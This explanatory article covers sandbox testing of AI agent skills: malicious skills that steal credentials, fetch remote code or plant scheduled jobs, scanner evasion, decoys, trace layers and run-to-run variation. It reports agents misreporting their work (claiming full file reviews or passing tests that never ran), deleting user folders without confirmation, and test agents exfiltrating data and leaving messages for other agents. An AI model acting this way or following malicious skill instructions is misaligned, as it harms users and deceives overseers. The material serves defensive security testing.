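# Dynamic testing of AI agent skills when runs differ: repeated runs, paired conditions and unreached paths

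## Agent skills and why one run shows little

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and data files, that a language-model agent loads to do one kind of job, such as filling in PDF forms or reviewing code. The host agent is the language model that reads and carries out the skill, together with the program that gives the model tools such as a shell, a file editor and a web client. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw are well-known host agents. Users install a skill by copying its folder to a place where the host agent looks for skills.

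*Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the SkillsMP platform indexed over 4 million skill files and ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw, hosted over 85,000 skills. The paper also cites earlier research in which freely downloadable skills often brought no significant improvement, so one reason to run a skill before relying on it is to find out whether it works.

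The other reason is to vet what a stranger has written. The security firm ESET (2026) analysed 900,000 skills between March and May 2026 and found over 3,000 malicious ones, about one in 300, plus 25,000 that it considered suspicious. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, judged 206 of 6,309 marketplace listings malicious, or about one in 30. The two rates are hard to compare because Pandey and colleagues left out the most and least popular skills and based their verdicts on a model's scores and a cut-off. Roughly a third of their listings with any sign of a threat were also openly published as hacking tools. Some skills are clearly dangerous, though. Pogorelec (2026) reports on one such group in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

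Reading a skill's files takes the least effort of any check, and it covers lines that no run would reach. But it often misses harmful acts that look ordinary in the files. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built a scanner that caught 93% of the data-theft skills in their test set and none of the 11 that attacked the user's own files, because a command that wipes a project folder has the same form as one that clears temporary files. Dynamic testing means running the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage, and recording what happens. A run is one execution of one task from a fixed starting state. The trace is the record of that run: messages, tool calls, outputs, and changes to files, processes and network. But one trace records only one of the courses the skill could have taken.

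### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill needs only one file, a text document named SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, requires this file to begin with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes what it does and when to use it. The header may also include a licence, a note on the environment the skill needs, and a list of tools. The body below the header is free text, such as steps, examples and edge cases. Authors usually put executable code in a folder called scripts, further documentation in references, and templates or lookup tables in assets, but they may add any other files.

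Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* describes how a host agent loads skills in stages. At the start of a session, the host agent searches certain project and user directories for folders that contain a SKILL.md file. It shows the model only each skill's name and description, which take up 50 to 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). When a task seems to match a description, the model loads the whole body of SKILL.md. It opens scripts and reference files when the body points to them. Most host agents let the model judge which skill matches instead of using keyword rules, though a user can usually force the choice by typing the skill's name as a command.

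Installing a skill therefore doesn't guarantee that a run will exercise it. On some runs the model never opens the skill, so the tester has tested only the bare agent. On others it loads the body but not the reference file containing the rule being tested. A loaded skill can also lose instructions during a task. When a long conversation fills the model's context, Claude Code summarises the conversation and carries over only the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, within a shared limit of 25,000, so an instruction near the end of a long SKILL.md may be dropped.

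### Whose permissions a skill uses

A skill has no account or privileges of its own. Its instructions enter the host agent's session and its scripts run there, with whatever files, network access and credentials the session already has. According to Pandey and colleagues, installing a skill adds no new privileges, but it gives the skill's author authority to direct an agent that may already have many. This is made worse because, according to Chen and colleagues in *SkillsMetric*, programs typically insert the contents of SKILL.md as a message from the user, which gives a third party's instructions the same standing as the user's own request.

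The list of tools in the header offers little protection. In Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user for confirmation, but it can still call every other tool. Blocking a tool requires a separate rule in the permission settings. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of the 6,061 headers they could parse had the list filled in, and 59% of those lists omitted something that the skill's files could do.

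To know what to watch for, a tester therefore has to read the files rather than the declaration. The tester also has to consider the session's permissions, which determine what behaviours are possible. No skill can steal a credential in a sandbox that has none, so a clean trace from that sandbox is no evidence that the skill doesn't steal credentials.

### Three kinds of branch

A branch is a point where execution can take more than one path. In a skill, the path taken may depend on a script, on how the model interprets an instruction, or on text created only during the run.

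Scripts in a skill branch the way ordinary software does. For example, a script might split any file above 10 megabytes and leave smaller ones whole. Given the same inputs and environment, it will normally produce the same result. But the model may call the script in one run and not in another, or call it with different arguments. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that writes lasting changes into the host agent's configuration, although no other file in the skill refers to the script. Their sandbox runs never invoked it.

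Written instructions branch less strictly than scripts because a language model interprets them. Given the line "if an invoice is unreadable, ask the user", the model may follow it, overlook it, read it more broadly than the author meant, or solve the problem some other way. The same line can therefore lead to different actions on different runs, even with the same files present. The Claude Code documentation warns skill authors that when a skill seems to have stopped working, its text is usually still in context and the model has chosen other tools or approaches. An attacker can use branches in scripts or instructions, and can also use the header. *MalSkillBench* (2026) lists metadata that biases the model's choice of skill as a hiding place, alongside instructions and scripts.

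Some instructions do not exist until the skill runs. Claude Code lets an author place a shell command inside SKILL.md, and the program replaces the command with its output before the model sees the text. The intended use is harmless, such as inserting the latest changes to a codebase, but the output could be any text, including text from a remote server. Because the program runs the command, the model cannot refuse it. Skills can also fetch new code in the middle of a task. ESET describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that downloaded and executed shell scripts, which led to the installation of a cryptocurrency miner and the theft of SSH keys, the login keys for remote machines. In such cases the harm may appear two or three stages after a harmless-looking start. A reviewer cannot find fetched text or code by reading the package, and one run shows only what the server sent that time.

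### An invented example: the invoice-filing skill

The following skill and its numbers are invented. A small firm installs a skill that files invoices. SKILL.md directs the host agent to take PDF invoices from an inbox folder, extract the supplier, date and amount with a bundled script, sort the files by supplier, and write a summary. The agent keeps intermediate files in a working folder. The skill does this job well but has two faults.

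In Behaviour A, the host agent deletes the working folder without asking, including anything the user had put there. It does this in 5% of ordinary runs, in response to a vague line about tidying up at the end of the instructions.

Behaviour B is a leak caused by another line, an instruction to attach "account records" to the summary. If a password file is present, the agent copies it into the output half the time. Only 2% of ordinary test environments contain such a file, and the leak doesn't occur without one.

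Both behaviours have parallels in the literature. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill whose documentation said it had a safeguard. A reviewing tool that only read the package relied on that statement and passed the skill. When Li and colleagues ran the task with and without the skill, they found that the skill led to a folder and its contents being deleted without the user's confirmation. The closest parallel to behaviour B is an illustrative example in *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) of a file organiser with a rule that selects files ending in .json and sends them "for review". The rule looks like routine file management until the folder contains auth.json, a file of login credentials.

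The per-run probability, p, is the chance that a given behaviour appears in one run under stated conditions. In ordinary runs, p is 0.05 for behaviour A, and for behaviour B it is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 if each run starts in a freshly chosen ordinary environment. If the two behaviours occur independently, the chance that one such run shows neither is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, so a tester who runs the skill once will most likely see only filed invoices.

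### Why a single run misses a behaviour

Behaviour A depends only on chance. Every ordinary run meets the conditions for it, but 19 times out of 20 the model tidies up in some milder way. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare this with flaky tests in conventional software, which can pass and then fail with no change to the program. Random sampling in the model is one of several sources of the variation. Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 of their scans, each of which combined a model's reading of the files with a sandbox run, and got the same verdict in 84% of cases. Most of the changes involved skills already close to the cut-off, but two skills that had passed as benign were flagged on the repeat.

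Behaviour B, by contrast, usually fails to appear because its trigger condition is absent. A trigger condition is whatever must hold for a piece of the skill's logic to run, such as a file, a date, a request or an earlier event. Li and colleagues name a missing file, credential or service response as a basic weakness of ordinary execution. Repetition does not help here, and the 1% figure can mislead a tester because it is an average over many environments. In 98 of 100 environments p is zero, and in the other two it is one half. A tester who runs the skill a thousand times in one sandbox without a password file will learn a lot about behaviour A but nothing about behaviour B, which remains dormant logic, meaning instructions or code that no run so far has carried out. If the tester adds a fake password file to the sandbox, a single run has an even chance of exposing the leak.

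Sometimes the condition holds and the agent still does not act. If the password file is there and the invented skill copies nothing, the model may have overlooked the instruction, or it may have recognised that the file held passwords and left it alone. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, using two models that newer ones have since surpassed. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a threat in 69.3% of its runs but refused outright in only 11.3%. In the other runs where it noticed a threat, it gave a warning but still carried out part of the task. The fake credential leaked in 1 of its 150 runs, and in 12 of 236 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models were not tested on identical sets of skills, so the comparison is loose. But all the skills were built to be malicious, so Claude's 149 runs without a leak show that a good outcome can be due to the model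 rather than the skill.

That matters because the user may later switch to another model, or the same model may comply next time. Lan and Xiao therefore give such runs a separate verdict, "harmful blocked". If the trace exposes a harmful branch and the agent refuses to take it, they still count the skill as malicious. This works only when the trace records the refusal. If a model ignores an instruction without saying so, the trace looks the same as if the model had never reached it.

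A tester often cannot tell which of these reasons applies. Pandey and colleagues found evidence in the files of half their 6,309 listings that the skill could use a shell, but they saw shell use in the sandbox for only 518 listings, about one in twelve. They attribute the gap to the few code paths that one session exercises, which surely explains much of it. But nearly every listing ran with the same fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and most ran only once, so chance and the model's own tendencies also affect the figure. Even the 518 may overstate how much shell use the test revealed as coming from the skills, because in a smaller group where the researchers also ran the agent without the skill, it used the shell every time.

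## Building the sandbox and deciding what counts as a finding

Before the first run, a tester has to decide what the sandbox will contain and what in the trace will count as a finding. Both decisions limit what the test can find. For example, a leak goes unreported if the trace doesn't record it.

### Isolation

Isolation comes first because the tester is about to give a stranger's instructions to an agent with a shell. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides isolation into three parts: which tools the model may call, whether it can damage or escape to the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. The toolkit offers Docker containers as the easy starting point, Kubernetes clusters for more complex environments, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. A virtual machine is the safer choice for a skill that already looks like malware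 because, unlike a container, it doesn't share the core of its operating system with the host.

AISI's toolkit keeps the model outside the sandbox and sends in only individual commands. Skill tests often can't do this, because the host agent is itself a program that runs on the user's computer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, ran Claude Code inside the container along with each skill. The skill may then be able to reach the host agent's settings and model login, so the login should belong to a throwaway account. The agent also needs to connect to its model. For this, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, allowed connections to a short list of addresses and blocked all others.

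Open internet access is risky even for professionals. In July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. AISI was testing models' hacking ability at the time, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and other agents found and used them. AISI had not built its monitoring to watch the runs live. A skill test rarely needs open internet access or disabled misuse filters.

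### Resetting the state before each run

If one run can leave something behind for the next, 20 runs are not 20 independent observations. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, showed this by replaying fixed tool calls without a model. In each pair of runs, run A asked a local service to write a value after a set delay, and run B then began with a fresh task. When both runs used the same copy of the service, A's write changed B's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay above zero. When the researchers waited for the write to finish, restored the service and checked its value before starting B, A's write changed B's score in none of 200 pairs. They chose the delays themselves, so these figures don't estimate how common carry-over is in practice, but they do show that a fresh task folder is not enough to keep runs independent.

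*DeltaBox* (2026) points out that a sandbox's state consists of its files and the memory of its running processes. Git and file-system snapshots restore only the files. If a tester restores only the processes, they resume on files that may have changed since the state was saved. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests coding agents on machines that an earlier agent has worked on, saves both and starts every run from an independent copy. Before using a saved state, it checks that the test program can connect, that the agent can execute commands and that the scoring works. For most skills, it is simpler to discard the container and start another from the same image, but those three checks are still worth making.

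The reset has to include the host agent's memory and settings. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies agents that save files between chats, and it starts each run from the same frozen baseline, which contains nothing from any task. Skill tests need the same precaution, because one run of a setup script like those Pandey and colleagues found would contaminate every later run.

### Decoys and stand-in services

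A decoy is a fake, monitored resource placed in the sandbox, such as a dummy credential file. If it is stolen, nothing real is lost, and testers can trace the theft. Chen and colleagues made fake keys in the formats of well-known providers and supplied them in the three ways that real skills receive keys, as environment variables, in configuration files, and as arguments when a skill's documentation called for them. Each key contained a marker unique to the skill. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the markers for every run, so a marker in an outgoing request identifies the run that leaked it.

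The task has to give the agent a reason to go near the decoy. When a skill's files suggest that it might steal SSH keys, Zhao and colleagues put a fake key in the usual place and ask the agent for ordinary work on a private code repository, without mentioning an attack. Li and colleagues also tailor the decoys to what each skill is supposed to do.

Ordinary files can be decoys too. Besides the fake password file, a test of the invented invoice-filing skill needs some of the user's own documents in the working folder. If the folder holds only intermediate files, behaviour A (the deletion) looks like routine cleanup.

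Many skills also call outside services, such as a mail server or a payment system. A stand-in is a local program that answers in the service's place and records what it receives. If nothing answers, the skill may stop before it reaches the behavior being tested. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that their detector missed some malicious skills because the servers no longer existed or the sandbox lacked the necessary keys and accounts.

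A stand-in server can't reproduce code that only the real server would send. A tester who ran the "debugging helper" skills that ESET described with the network closed would have recorded an attempt to download a script but learned nothing about the cryptocurrency miner behind it. Ji and colleagues let their sandbox connect out directly and kept real secrets out of it. This protects the tester's data, but a skill could still attack other people's systems. A cautious tester can begin with stand-ins and allow particular addresses later if a trace justifies it.

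### The clock, the time limit and unfinished work

Some logic depends on the date, so the tester should set the sandbox's clock deliberately and record the setting. Moving the clock forward can also make scheduled jobs come due during a test. If the shift is large enough that certificates appear to have expired, encrypted connections will fail.

Time limits per run ranged from 120 seconds in Chen and colleagues' study to 300 in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) and 900 in Ji and colleagues' study. Ji and colleagues' detector took about 153 seconds per skill on average, which is longer than Chen and colleagues' limit. The studies used different models and tasks, so this doesn't prove that 120 seconds was too short, but a tester should check how many runs hit the limit before relying on a batch of clean runs.

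Harm can also come after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs an hourly job and exits. The system's scheduler later starts a script that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. If the tester has already deleted the sandbox, the trace shows the new scheduled job but not the attack. Checking too early can also make a success look like a failure. In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay, scoring at the moment the agent stopped recorded all 150 delayed writes as failures, but every one succeeded when the researchers waited.

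They suggest keeping a list of anything a run started that may still be active, such as background processes, queued requests and scheduled jobs, and following each item until it finishes or the tester confirms that it was cancelled. Few published tests seem to do this. Of ten public test protocols they reviewed, six did not specify what happens to unfinished work before scoring.

### What each recording layer shows

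A good trace has several layers, because each one misses something that another records.

| Layer | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent messages | Reported actions, stated reasons, refusals | Whether any of it happened |
| Tool calls | Commands the agent requested and the results it received | What a script or shell command did once it started |
| System calls (requests from programs to the operating system) | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The reason for an action, and the text of encrypted traffic |
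| File changes (snapshots before and after) | Files added, altered or deleted | Reading, and files that existed only between the snapshots |
| Network traffic | Destinations, timing and volume | The contents, when encrypted |

Agent messages are the easiest layer to read and the least reliable. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models file-review tasks small enough for the model to hold every file at once, and used the tool calls to check which files it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files in its final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" although its log contained no test run, only searches through the test files. Neither paper is about skills, but a tester who relies on the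 agent's closing summary of a skill run has the same problem.

Tool calls are better evidence, but Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command can do things a tool-call log misses, because the log records only the command itself. System-call records show those effects but not the reason for them, so an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as one writing malware. Their monitoring tool, also called AgentSight, reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the point where the program encrypts and decrypts them, records system activity, and links the two by process ancestry, timing and matching text. In their tests this slowed the agent by about 3%.

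That linking fails for the hourly job, because the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent and the delay is far too long. Bao and colleagues solve this by labeling every file and connection the agent touches, so that a process that later opens the file inherits the label. Their tool traced the attack back to the request that began it and added at most 8% to running time. They tried it on only two attack cases and did not measure how often it makes a wrong link or misses one. A tester can get much of the benefit by running the test in a container used for nothing else and recording every process in it. *MalSkillBench* follows the agent and all its descendants, which leaves less to sift through but misses anything the scheduler starts.

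Chen and colleagues found 1,371 credential problems caused by careless development, and in 73.5% of them, scripts or logs exposed a secret in their output. The host agent passes a script's printed output to the model, so a forgotten debugging line can put a password into the conversation. On the network, this leak looks like normal traffic to the model's provider, so to catch it the tester has to save the printed output and search it for the decoys' markers.

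### Saying, attempting and completing

Evidence about an agent's action can be a statement, an attempt or an effect, from weakest to strongest. An effect is a completed change or data flow that appears in the trace. In the invoice example, a message that "account records are attached" is a statement. A command to copy the password file is an attempt, which may fail if the output folder is full. The effect is the decoy's marker appearing in the output file.

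An entry in an action log does not prove that the action had its intended effect. In a shopping task in *Claim Laundering* (2026), the log shows clicks on the required product options, but the page still shows them unselected. In some versions the agent also claims success. *HINTBench* (2026) recommends judging an action separately from the agent's later report of it. If a mail tool returns an error and the agent tells the user that the message was sent, a tester should record the failed send and the false report as separate events.

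SkillSentry (Li and colleagues) counts only completed effects as findings. This is a sensible way to avoid accusing a skill's author because of something the model only wrote. But the sandbox can prevent some effects from completing. If it blocks all outgoing traffic, for example, no data theft can succeed, and the best available evidence is a blocked request containing a decoy's marker. The tester should therefore write down before the first run which attempts will count, and report them separately from completed effects.

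Not every effect is a violation, since many skills have to send a credential somewhere to work. Chen and colleagues' sandbox flagged 1,427 skills, and reviewers cleared 907 of them after comparing their behaviour with their documentation. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) ran 4,287 suspicious skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. Another 605 set off the runtime alarms but mostly turned out to be legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs. An effect therefore counts as a finding only if it goes beyond both the user's request and the skill's disclosed behaviour. The tester also has to show that the skill caused the effect, by comparing these runs with runs that lack the skill.

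### Refusals, blocked actions and broken runs

The verdict is "unresolved" when a required test never reached the behaviour that the tester set out to exercise. Zhao and colleagues call this result inconclusive. They count a suspicion about a skill as confirmed when the trace shows the predicted harm, and as refuted only when the run demonstrably reached the suspicious step, all the monitoring was working, and the harm did not follow. Timeouts, gaps in the recording and agents that would not start the skill all make the result inconclusive.

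This rule works well for a script, which will normally do the same thing again, but it is too generous for a written instruction. A single run in which the agent reaches the line about tidying up and deletes nothing is weak evidence against a behaviour that appears in 5% of runs.

How to count a refusal depends on when it happens. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of Smyth and colleagues' five tasks outright, so it contributed 40 runs while the other models contributed 100 each. Those refusals gave no information about how it would have reported its work. If an agent instead opens the skill, reads an instruction to send away a password file and declines, the run has reached the behaviour. It counts as a run without an effect for that model, but the instruction still counts against the skill, as in Lan and Xiao's "harmful blocked" verdict.

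*MalSkillBench* defines three outcomes for skills that attack through their instructions: the agent's behaviour changed as the attacker intended, the agent noticed and refused, or the agent behaved normally. An agent that behaved normally may never have opened the file with the instruction, so a tester should check the tool calls to see whether it did.

An action that the sandbox blocks counts as an attempt by the model, even though it resembles a refusal. Recording it as a refusal would make the model look more cautious than it was.

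Some runs break because the container fails to start, the model's provider returns an error, or a missing package stops the script. *SWE-Residual* doesn't count a zero score as a failed attempt if an infrastructure error caused it. A skill test needs a similar rule that broken runs don't count as clean, because they usually contain no harmful effect and will pass unless someone checks. If eight of 20 runs of the invoice skill crashed before the tidying step, the tester has 12 usable observations for behaviour A.

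The skill may have caused the crashes in these eight runs. An agent that deletes the working folder too early, for example, could easily make the next script fail. A tester who deletes and repeats every crashed run would lose that evidence. It is safer to look at the trace of each crashed run first, rerun only those that failed for outside reasons, and report how many were rerun.

### SkillDetonate: following marked data

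SkillDetonate, Ji and colleagues' detector, follows data from where the agent reads it to where it ends up. It runs each skill in one session, with an ordinary host agent in a Docker container, and controls what the agent gets when it opens a file. The agent gets the real contents of the skill's own files, but only a marker like "#data1" for a sensitive file such as an SSH key. Any other file outside the skill's folder appears not to exist.

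SkillDetonate then follows the markers. Because the agent never receives the secret, any later command that contains "#data1" must derive from that file, even if the marker has passed through the model's context. For programs, SkillDetonate uses a broader rule and treats every file a process writes after reading marked data as marked. It can therefore trace data through compression and encryption, which would defeat a search for the marker's text, but it also treats unrelated output from the same process as marked.

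SkillDetonate reaches a verdict by checking the trail against two rules. Marked data must not reach a network address outside an approved list, and the skill must not write outside approved folders or run programs from untrusted sources. If the skill writes a new instruction file during the run, SkillDetonate also gives that file to the agent.

These rules would cover behaviour B if the password file were on the list of sensitive files and the summary went to an outside address. They would probably miss behaviour A, because the tester would have to approve the invoice skill's working folder for the skill to do its job, and neither rule covers deleting an approved folder.

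SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the artificial malicious skills in a benchmark that included their original form and two disguised forms, and it raised false alarms on 2% of harmless skills. With a fourth form, a disguise from another research group, the average detection rate was 94.8%. When Ji and colleagues simply asked the same model whether each skill was malicious, it caught 56% and raised false alarms on 14%.

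SkillDetonate detected 87.3% of real malicious skills, again averaged over original and disguised forms. Ji and colleagues tested 622 of the 703 skills they started with, keeping only those whose harm they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. The detection rate for the undisguised skills alone was 87.6%, or about 78% if the 81 excluded skills count as misses. A static scanner from Cisco caught 98.6% of the same undisguised skills, so reading the files is still worthwhile when a sandbox is available. The scanner's rate fell to about 10% on the disguised versions, while SkillDetonate's never fell below 83%.

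Ji and colleagues also removed the two main mechanisms one at a time. Without the marked data, detection on the benchmark hardly changed, at 95.8%, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, because a harmless skill that opens a sensitive file or a network connection then looks like one that steals data. Without the step that gives new instruction files to the agent, detection fell to 74.7%. Testing a skill takes about 14,100 tokens and two and a half minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner.

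SkillDetonate missed some real malicious skills, mostly because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not act on it, which left no effect to detect. Missing servers, keys and accounts explained other misses, and a few runs exceeded the 900-second limit. Ji and colleagues attribute the main cause to natural language itself. But they ran each skill in a single session, so their results can't show whether an agent that did not act on an instruction might have done so on another run.

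### Keeping blocked actions as evidence

*The Devil Wears Markdown* deals with the same problem by counting what the agent declined to do. Truong-Le and colleagues tell the agent in the sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8, to exercise each skill safely, skip anything dangerous, and record what it skipped and why. A fixed scheme then scores the evidence from 0 to 100. Behaviour that the trace shows the agent carrying out keeps its full severity score, plus 15% if several independent records confirm it. A clearly dangerous instruction that the agent blocked still scores at least 85 points if it appears in the skill's files. Security warnings from the agent with no source in the files can score at most 25 points, which is below the 35 needed to call a skill malicious.

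The scheme therefore treats a blocked attack almost like a completed one and gives less weight to talk alone. That seems right for deciding whether a skill is malicious. However, the weights are a matter of judgement, and the researchers did not test how much the results depend on them.

The system was tested on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills and scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A group of language models that read only each skill's files scored 0.70, with 21 false alarms. Adding evidence from the sandbox run raised the score to 0.85 and cut the false alarms to five. Also adding findings from a static scan raised the score to 0.89, with the same number of false alarms. Adding the static findings without the run evidence lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.50, because the models then missed 52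 of the 80 malicious skills.

Some of the gain from the run evidence may come from having a second, perhaps better, model read the files, rather than from running the skill. The run evidence includes what Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after inspecting the files, while a different model, Qwen3.5 122B, gave the final verdict.

The instruction to avoid danger also limits what the test can measure. The test can show which actions a skill calls for, but not how often an ordinary agent would take them, because ordinary users don't give that instruction. To measure the per-run probability of behaviour A, a tester has to let the agent work under its normal instructions, with the sandbox as the only protection.

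Truong-Le and colleagues warn that one sandbox attempt doesn't cover everything a skill can do, and that seeing no malicious action is not enough to call a skill benign. Their own results have this weakness because they ran each skill once and used the same saved evidence for both the 0.85 and the 0.89. The agent might have tried different actions on another run, and the models might have produced different verdicts from the same evidence, so nobody knows how many of the 140 verdicts would change in a repeat test.

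## Where the variation between runs comes from

Two runs with the same skill, task and files can end differently because the model picks words at random, the server rounds numbers differently, the provider has changed something, or a tool returns a different result.

### Random choice of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software called the sampler turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At temperature 0 the sampler always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

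Lowering the temperature to make runs repeat changes the behaviour under test. Suppose behaviour A in the invented invoice skill depends on a single token. At temperature 1, the model assigns a 5% probability to a command that deletes the working folder and 95% to a milder one. At temperature 0.5, the chance of deletion falls to 0.3%, and at 0 it disappears. A tester using greedy decoding (temperature 0) would never see a deletion, while users at temperature 1 would lose files in one run out of 20.

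Many recent models don't let the tester choose the temperature. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model accepts only a temperature of 1.0, and its developer, Anthropic, tells users of the newer Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message with the same restriction.

### Rounding that depends on server load

Even greedy decoding doesn't make a hosted model's output repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

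A server handles requests from many users in a batch, and how it divides up its sums depends on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. In a batch of one, the server may split the work between two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four, each processor has enough to do, so one processor adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control which other requests are in it.

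Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that load on a single graphics processor (GPU) can change the output. When they sent one request at a time with greedy decoding, all 20 repeats of each prompt produced the same text. With other requests running, 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one text. Moving to other hardware can also change the output, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* lists the number and version of the GPUs among the causes.

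### Changes by the provider

Provider updates are harder to notice, because runs on the same afternoon will usually all use the same version. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights (the numbers a model has learned in training) or configuration behind a model ID. The promise doesn't cover the short names of some older models, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which point to the latest dated version. It also doesn't cover the software around the model, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to this software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, but gives no measurements.

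A tester should therefore use a full model ID and record the date of each run and the version of the host agent. Setting every option explicitly also helps, because defaults change between models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default effort level, which controls how much the model reasons, changed from high in Opus 5 to medium in Opus 5.5.

The safety classifiers in Opus 5.5 can also decline a request, and developers can set up an automatic retry on another model. If a suspicious skill triggers the classifiers, a second model could then finish a run that the first one started. The tester should switch off this retry or log which model gave each response.

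### Tools, network and timing

Huo and colleagues point out that tool outputs contain noise, gaps and unexpected results. A web search may return different pages an hour later, or a package manager may install a newer version. Resetting the sandbox doesn't prevent these differences, because they originate outside it.

Timing can make runs differ even without a network. If the agent opens a file before a background process has finished writing it, the agent reads an incomplete file. *ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) describes a system that tests car touchscreens and waits three seconds after each tap before checking the screen again. A fixed wait removes small timing differences, but it doesn't help when something takes longer than the wait.

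### How a small difference grows

Given a task, an agent's model writes some reasoning and a tool call, and the tool returns a result. The model reads all of this before it writes again, so one different word can lead to a different command, which returns a different result, and from there the runs have less and less in common.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 traces to measure how much scores vary between runs. They combined three models with two host programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 coding tasks. In each task the agent had to fix a reported fault in a real software project, and automated tests checked the fix. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

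A score averaged over 500 tasks hides much of the variation in each task. In one combination, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% every time (pass^5). It therefore solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts but not in others.

Scores still varied between runs at temperature 0. For the model Qwen3-32B in one host program, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in the simpler of the two host programs. Bjarnason and colleagues name rounding, tools and timing as possible sources of the remaining variation, but they didn't measure them separately.

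The traces diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview, they first differed at a median of token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. The median fell within the first 1% of the trace.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a function to the web framework Django. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for the first 93 tokens. Then it planned to search for the relevant piece of code in one run, and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new function in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied more of the code and succeeded.

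This plausibly explains how a trivial difference grew, but it is one example. Two runs can also differ in wording and then issue the same commands. Bjarnason and colleagues didn't restart the Django runs from token 94 many times to see whether that choice of words decided the outcome. All three models are well behind today's best, so the exact figures may not carry over to a current host agent.

### Different actions behind the same score

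A skill tester usually needs to know what the agent did, which can vary between runs even when the score doesn't. If a test of the invoice skill checks only that the invoices were filed, a run that also deletes the user's files gets the same passing score as one that leaves them alone.

Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the actions themselves across repeated runs of 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent works with patient records and orders tests, drugs or referrals. They tested two small models at two temperatures and ran each task five times with identical inputs for each combination, for a total of 1,000 runs. They counted two runs as the same only if both sent the same orders to the same addresses.

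With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, the agent placed an order in at least one run for 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs for every one of them. For 26 of these tasks, the agent placed an order in some runs but not in others. In most of the runs without an order, the agent said it had finished, so its messages gave no sign of an omission. For 28 tasks, the content of the orders differed, for example in the medical code, a recorded value or the dose.

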